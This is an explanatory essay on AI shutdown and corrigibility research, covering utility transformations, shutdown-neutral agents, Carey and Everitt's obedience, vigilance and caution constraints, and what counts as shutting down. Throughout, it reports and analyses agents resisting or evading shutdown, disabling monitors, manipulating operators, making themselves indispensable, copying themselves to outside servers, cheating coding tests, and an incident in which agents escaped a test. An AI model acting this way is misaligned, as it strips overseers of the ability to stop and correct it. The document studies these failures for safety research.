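Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses any shutdown request. If it can't refuse, the detour becomes its best choice. After the transformation, it takes the direct route and accepts any request. The detour no longer helps, because the reward for the direct route is already calculated as if no request will stop the agent. The agent also gains nothing by causing a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one even if none arrives.

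In the experiment, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89.1% of runs with both tiles working and 92.2% with only the designated one working. Requests arrived about 90% of the time, so the agents accepted nearly all of them. When no designated request could arrive, all 64 reached the goal.

Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well on the original goal as the original agent does until the first request. No other goal that accepts changes can lead to better performance, if performance is measured as though the agent kept its goal through every request. The transformed agent may outperform the original because it doesn't use resources to block requests.

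The proof has several conditions. The original goal must not depend on which goals the agent has, as a goal of "always want what I want now" would. An action must have the same effects whatever goal the agent has, which rules out people treating the transformed agent differently. (Hudson expects that they would cooperate with it more.) Every way of blocking requests, apart from refusing them, must also leave the agent worse off. If the agent can cut the channel without loss, the transformation gives it no reason not to.

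The agent must also predict accurately what would happen if it refused, and it can learn this only by sometimes refusing. Hudson suggests that during training the choice to accept should at first take effect only some of the time, and more often as training continues. This method builds a working way to refuse shutdown into the agent, which the agent can use if the training fails. The task score doesn't measure this risk. A threshold agent doesn't need to be able to refuse shutdown.

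Hudson gave three language models 64 coding problems each. The transformation cut the rate at which they disabled their monitor from 87.5% to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5, from 32.8% to 0% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 100% to 0% for GLM-5-Turbo. With the transformed goal, the models wrote code that passed the tests by cheating 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% when they had the ordinary goal and could disable the monitor, so they lost no performance on this measure. But the prompt described the new goal as acting as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the models may simply have obeyed that instruction. To test the incentive itself, researchers would have to train a model on the transformed reward without that instruction.

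The gridworld results are better evidence that the method makes an agent willing to stop with little or no loss in task performance, but this isn't the same as what a threshold produces. In the computing job, a transformed agent evaluates each action as if it will refuse to shut down, so it chooses the most valuable option, starting copies on outside servers (A). It loses no task performance, but its shutdown score is 0.20 because the copies keep running four times out of five, even though the agent accepts the command willingly.

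The extended version for agents that create other agents would exclude A if the designer had listed A as an action that creates agents nobody can correct. The agent would then run the job without checkpoints (B) and lose 20 units. Under Hudson's theorem, there is still no performance loss, because performance is measured by a goal that already includes the penalty for creating such agents. Measured by U_N, the extended version causes the same kind of loss as a threshold. It also leaves B's shutdown score at 0.60, because B creates no agents.

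### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's proposal is meant to remove an agent's motive for resisting shutdown. The agent would prefer one outcome to another only if operators shut it down after the same length of time in both. Given a choice between a short run and a long one, it would choose at random, no matter how much more it could achieve in the long one.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave like this in small grids, each with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and have time to reach a coin worth 4. They want the agent to press the button half the time and to collect the best coin it can whether or not it presses the button.

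The training repeats the same grid many times without letting the agent remember its earlier choices. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a number below 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose a long run in each of the first two rounds. In the third round, the best coin in a long run earns 0.9 and the best coin in a short run earns about 1.11. Alternating would work well, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so the best it can do is choose at random. Dividing by m also makes a coin worth 4 in a long run earn as much as a coin worth 2 in a short one.

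Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms and tested them on 200 new grids. They defined usefulness as the share of available coin value an agent collected, given the run length it chose. Their agents scored 0.74 with both algorithms, against 0.67 and 0.64 for agents trained in the ordinary way. They suggest that random choice kept the agents from memorising the training grids. Their agents may also have scored higher partly because they chose short runs more often, and short runs are easier to play well. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored the maximum of 1 with either kind of training.

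The usefulness score leaves out the main loss in task performance. An agent that gets the coin worth 2 half the time and the coin worth 4 half the time has a perfect score, but it collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of the coins collected would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they rejected that measure because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer runs.

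The size of this loss depends on the coin values. In the 1,000 language model tests, the model took the smaller coin 564 times. The researchers drew the smaller coins from values of 30 to 50 and the larger ones from values up to 55, which gives averages of about 40 and 48. The model therefore collected roughly 9% less than if it had always taken the larger coin. With the coin values used in training, taking each coin half the time would lose about 21%.

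Thorstad argues that there is no limit to how large the loss can be. Even if pressing the button would let the agent reach a thousand coins, the agent still presses it only half the time. He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will wish you had kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. Someone who reasons this way ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time.

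An agent that chooses evenly between two run lengths gets the better run half the time, so it can lose at most half of what an ordinary agent would collect, although there is no limit on how many coins that could be. If it chooses evenly among ten lengths and only one is worth anything, it could lose 90%.

Cullen and colleagues don't expect advanced agents to toss coins like this in practice. They rely on a proof by Thornley that, under some further conditions, such an agent will act as if nothing it does can change how likely it is to be shut down at any given time. It can still invest, plan ahead and choose firmly between actions. This answers the coin example well, because a real agent can rarely fix exactly how long it will run. But the agent's performance still suffers in another way, because it ignores any effect of its actions on how long it will run.

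Thornley gives an example in which an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running later, it will earn another $100 either way. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. The expected value is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the agent steals because stealing earns it a dollar more whether the shutdown comes early or late. The operators can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, as Thornley replies, but they learn of the problem by losing the money.

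A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a direct test of this trade-off in two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was given 500 problems in which it could delay its shutdown. Delaying always raised its expected score but lowered its score for each possible length of run. On average, Qwen chose to delay with probability 0.62 before training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's probability fell from 0.42 to 0.23. A model gave up some expected score each time it declined to delay, so these probabilities indicate how often being neutral about shutdown reduced expected score, but not by how much. Training also made Llama less likely to delay shutdown when a delay would have improved its score for every length of run, a loss that the theory doesn't require.

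Thorstad concludes that researchers should establish how often and why agents resist shutdown before sacrificing much to prevent it. This is reasonable for methods that make an agent worse at every task where more time would help. It is a weaker objection to a threshold, because a threshold doesn't reduce performance on jobs that the agent can already do in a way that is easy to stop.

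## What the threshold leaves unprotected

The threshold applies only after somebody presses the shutdown button. An agent that talks people out of pressing it can still pass any threshold, including θ = 1. Åslund and Carey exclude this by assuming that the agent can't influence the button, but their rule doesn't ensure this, and many agents work by talking to the people who are supposed to stop them.

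### An agent that obeys every instruction

Carey and Everitt model the problem in their Example 25. An AI system first chooses whether to manipulate its operator. The operator then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the system complies. Half of all operators are better off if the system continues, and half if it stops. Without manipulation, every operator gives the right instruction. Manipulation makes no difference to the first group, but it keeps half of the second group from asking for shutdown.

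| Case | Probability | Operator's utility without manipulation | Operator's utility with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off if the system continues | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Better off if it stops, and manipulation fails | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Better off if it stops, and manipulation works | 1/4 | 0 | −3 |
| Expected utility | | 1/2 | −1/4 |

Manipulation lowers the operator's expected utility from 1/2 to −1/4, which is worse than the 0 from shutting the system down at the start. (The paper's printed formula for the operator's utility swaps the 3 and the 4, which would make the system harmful to every operator. The values in the table are the ones that produce the paper's −1/4.)

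Yet the manipulative system has a perfect shutdown score, v_S = 1, because it shuts down with probability 1 if something forces a press of the shutdown button. An honest system does the same. Both pass every threshold, so the choice between them depends on task value. The system earns 1 for continuing and a small extra reward, γ, for manipulating, so under the threshold rule it manipulates for any γ above 0. The threshold doesn't limit the harm this can cause. If continuing were worth −3,000 to the operators who need a shutdown, manipulation would lower expected utility to about −750, and v_S would still be 1.

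Designers could easily create such a γ by accident. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend with it, and almost anything that makes a conversation harder to leave would raise its reward.

An agent can also avoid situations where people are able to stop it. In Carey's 2017 game, hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders gives people an expected reward of 0.9, but this fails if a faulty agent can find a route around the states where people can give the order. Defining a press as the operator's decision to stop the agent covers both this evasion and an agent that cuts the channel. It doesn't help in Example 25, because the manipulated operator never decides to stop the system. To cover that case, the designer would have to define a press by whether the operator *should* have decided to stop it.

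### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt take that step in their Algorithm 4, which can be seen as the successor to the threshold rule. It uses the person's true utility, written W here, with 0 as a neutral level. W_stop is what that utility would be if the agent shut down at its final step. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest expected task reward that satisfies three constraints:

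P(shutdown | do(press)) = 1

P(the person is vigilant) = 1

E[W_stop] ≥ 0

**Obedience**, the first constraint, is the threshold rule at θ = 1, which only idling satisfies in the computing job.

**Vigilance** means that the person asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. If i is everything the person can observe when deciding, a vigilant person presses the button whenever

E[W | i] < E[W_stop | i]

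Suppose a job is worth 70 to people if it goes well and −500 if it has a fault, and stopping it is worth 0. A warning light means the chance of a fault is 20%. With the light on, continuing has an expected value of 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 500 = −44, so a vigilant operator stops the job without waiting to be sure, even though it is fine four times out of five. The definition of vigilance allows unnecessary stops, so an operator who always presses the shutdown button is vigilant too. Better information about the agent's plans lets people stay vigilant while stopping it less often.

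**Caution** requires that shutting down does no harm on balance. Carey and Everitt add it because an obedient agent with a vigilant operator can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an agent might move a hospital's records into a format that only it can read. Stopping it would do so much damage that the operator would have no reason to request shutdown.

The algorithm chooses only among policies that satisfy all three constraints, so it returns one whenever one exists (Proposition 19). In Example 25, the algorithm rules out manipulation, so the system gives up γ and operators get their expected utility of 1/2.

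Algorithm 4 also fixes a fault in the threshold rule that is unrelated to manipulation. Algorithm 4 maximises expected reward using the real probability of a press, so in the earlier example of a daily shutdown at five o'clock, the agent won't start a ten-hour computation at four. But the agent has a reason to talk the operators out of the shutdown, and the vigilance constraint forbids this only on days when they need the shutdown.

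### Why the three constraints protect people

If an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance, the person's expected utility is at least 0 (Proposition 6). The proof divides the person's possible observations into those where continuing is worse in expectation than stopping, and the rest.

1. Where continuing is worse, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down. The person therefore gets exactly what stopping gives: E[W | i] = E[W_stop | i].
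2. For every other observation, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so E[W | i] ≥ E[W_stop | i].
3. Averaging over all observations gives E[W] ≥ E[W_stop].
4. Caution makes E[W_stop] at least 0, so E[W] is at least 0 as well.

Step 1 uses obedience and vigilance, and step 4 uses caution. A variation on Example 25 shows what happens when each is missing. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Continuing is worth 1 in good conditions and −3 in bad ones, and stopping is worth 0 except in the last row.

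| Constraint dropped | What happens in bad conditions | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | The person asks, and the agent stops | 1/2 |
| Obedience | The person asks, and the agent continues | −1 |
| Vigilance | The person doesn't ask | −1 |
| Caution | Stopping would be worth −4, so the person is right not to ask | −1 |

An agent that knows what people want but doesn't obey them can become harmful if their wishes change. One version of Carey and Everitt's chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the user gets an expected utility of 1/2, the same as from an honest chatbot, although the shutdown score is 0. If the user's wishes changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, its expected utility for them would be −1, while shutting it down would give 0.

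Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 generalises this using Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive for a given change in people's values if, after that change, they would still do at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down. According to the theorem, an agent meets this condition for every change that leaves people vigilant if, and only if, it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Even a rare lapse in either makes the agent fail, because people might come to have values under which that lapse is a disaster.

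Designers can't reach a probability of 1 in practice, but the proof is easy to adapt. Let q be the probability of a lapse in vigilance, and let D be the most by which continuing can be worse for people than stopping. The agent continues when it should stop only if the person fails to ask or the shutdown fails, so

E[W] ≥ E[W_stop] − (q + 1 − v_S) · D

With a shutdown score of 0.95, a lapse probability of 0.10 and a D of 1,000, people could end up 150 units worse off than if they always stopped the agent. Raising the shutdown score to 0.999 lowers this to 101, but in the computing job it would also reduce task value by 60 units. Halving the lapse probability to 0.05 instead lowers it to 100 without changing which action the agent chooses. Once θ is fairly high, a designer may do more good by helping operators notice problems than by raising θ further.

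### How often people fail to ask

Even without manipulation, q is unlikely to be small. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and was caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The danger was visible, and anyone was allowed to press the button. The overseer of an AI agent usually has a harder job, and Perez notes that people's attention fades when they monitor a process that rarely requires intervention.

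A perfect shutdown score is little help when operators don't realise that the agents they need to stop are their own. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly clear authority to intervene in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly the technical capacity to stop in cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous systems. A threshold on v_S helps only with technical capacity. The percentages are rough because language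 models did the classifying and the data cover only reported cases, but it seems clear that many failures happen before anyone issues a command.

### What the guarantee still allows

Proposition 6 guarantees people an expected utility of at least 0, which may be far below what they could have had. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could satisfy all three constraints by curing cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The good it does would outweigh the manipulation, so a vigilant person wouldn't need to stop it. The agent could also manipulate people into being vigilant.

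An agent should probably have some influence over shutdown requests. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem omits the usual ban on causing such requests, because an agent heading for a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. A vigilance constraint fits this view better than a ban on all influence, since an agent that reports its own fault makes a needed shutdown request more likely.

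The constraints also work as intended only if the request comes from the right person. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. A test that counted the stranger's message as a press would have recorded a success.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker standard, under which an agent is safe if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. The standard doesn't depend on a person's vigilance, and the designer can require caution by counting only harmless shutdowns. But the paper acknowledges that an agent may resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, and still meet the standard. The standard therefore offers little protection if the agent can do damage before it shuts down.

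### The constraints need the utility that nobody has

Carey and Everitt raise a serious objection to their own algorithm. Vigilance and caution both refer to W, the person's true utility, but a designer who could write W down could build an agent that maximises it, and would have little need for a shutdown button.

The constraints require somewhat less than a full utility function. Vigilance needs only a comparison between continuing and stopping, and a designer who can't rank every possible outcome may still be confident that stopping is better when an agent is copying itself to strangers' computers. But the agent has to make this comparison for every policy it considers, including ones no designer has imagined. It is likely to find some where the comparison is wrong, for the same reason that actions with overestimated shutdown scores tend to pass a threshold.

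This gives up much of the threshold's appeal. Errors in U_N can't affect which actions pass a threshold, but an error about what people value can let a harmful policy pass Algorithm 4's constraints. Only obedience still depends purely on cause and effect.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has the same problem. It proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent can have either property without the other. To show that its own design benefits people, it relies on Proposition 6 and assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that shutting down does no harm on average. The design rewards true statements, which should make vigilance easier, but the proof doesn't derive vigilance from this.

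### Substitutes for vigilance and caution

Since W isn't available, Carey and Everitt suggest existing methods that might approximate the two constraints without it. They expect some of these to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

To help the operator stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of them, or designers could train the agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. Both would give the operator more information to base a decision on, but neither ensures that the operator pays attention, and an agent that describes its own plans can choose what to emphasise. Debate seems better because an opposing adviser has a reason to bring up what the agent left out.

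Carey and Everitt also mention indifference methods as a way to discourage lying. These can remove an agent's motive to lie in order to prevent a button press, but both forms of indifference fail in Example 25, where the system manipulates its operator to earn γ. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might detect lies whatever the motive. But an agent can also keep people from pressing the button with flattery or a careful selection of true facts, which a lie detector would miss.

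To make an agent more cautious, they suggest methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects, such as attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals. This penalty could stop the agent from converting the hospital's records in one step, but it may be less effective against gradual dependence. If an agent takes over one ward's staff rota each week, every step is small and easy to undo, but after a year there may be nobody left who can draw up the rotas by hand. These methods also suit some jobs badly. For example, an agent that runs a power grid can't do its work without large effects.

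Designers could measure both properties more directly. They could estimate q by planting obvious faults in an agent's work and counting how often operators stop the agent. They could check caution by switching the agent off in planned drills and seeing what breaks. These tests need agreement only about clear cases, not a complete account of what people value. They would miss subtle manipulation, since the designers choose the faults, but they would reveal an operator who no longer checks the agent's work.

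### What counts as shutting down

Although obedience doesn't depend on what people value, it depends on what counts as shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that cutting the power is enough for a simple program, but not for a system that runs an electricity network or has given its work to other agents.

Suppose an agent runs a regional power grid and can save money by closing the control room that people could use to run the grid themselves. The table gives invented shutdown scores for closing the room and for keeping it open, under three definitions of shutdown.

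| What counts as shutdown | v_S with the control room open | v_S with the control room closed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's main program halts | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The program and all its helpers halt | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| All of them halt, and people are running the grid within ten minutes | 0.95 | 0.10 |

At θ = 0.95, the first two definitions allow the agent to close the control room, which it does because this raises its task value. Its operators could then almost certainly switch it off, but doing so would black out the region. A shutdown score of 0.999 means very little here, because nobody was worried about whether the agent could be switched off. The third definition makes the agent keep the room open. It also provides some of the protection of the caution constraint, and it requires the designer to know only what a safe handover looks like, not people's whole utility function.

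A more demanding definition of U_S also creates a risk, because after a press the agent maximises U_S and so pursues everything in the definition with all its abilities. If U_S requires a stable grid, the agent has a reason to stay active and keep control until the grid is stable. Soares and colleagues similarly point out that an agent required to dispose of hazardous materials before it stops could satisfy the wording of that rule in a way nobody intended. A fixed time limit, like the ten minutes in the table, reduces this risk because most of the preparation then has to happen before a press.

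When an agent delegates work, it is unclear what counts as part of the agent. Holtman considers penalising an agent for any sub-agent it has created that can't be stopped, but this requires definitions of "stopped" and "originally created by the agent" that leave as few loopholes as possible. In his example, the agent has founded and subsidises a hobby club where people build engines for the agent's cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably stop paying the subsidies, but it isn't clear that it has any right to disband the club. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point for deciding what belongs to the agent.

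That would work for copies of the agent on servers it rents, because it controls the rental. It would work less well for a case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), where a system sends its source code to another AI system before people switch the sender off. The other system may belong to somebody else, and the sender may have nothing left to stop. The designer would do better to count the transfer as a loss of shutdown ability, so that the agent has a low v_S as soon as it sends the code.

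Stopping many agents at once can also be dangerous, even when stopping any one of them is safe. *ARCHES* compares this to a hospital, which can manage if one doctor takes a sick day but not if all of them do. If most of the agents stop, the few that continue may act unsafely without the rest of the system. Testing each agent's shutdown score separately would miss both problems, so designers should also test a shutdown of the whole group. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents, and that oversight is hard when agents and their sub-agents interact at superhuman speed.

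Perez offers a more practical way to define part of shutdown. A language model's output has no effect until an ordinary program carries it out, for example by sending an email or running a command. People can stop that program by revoking its passwords and digital keys or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. Part of U_S could therefore require that none of the agent's access still works, which testers can check without the agent's cooperation.

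The threshold doesn't cover processes that continue without the agent. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can come to a halt "in a safe state", but somebody has to specify that state for each kind of work before v_S can measure anything useful.
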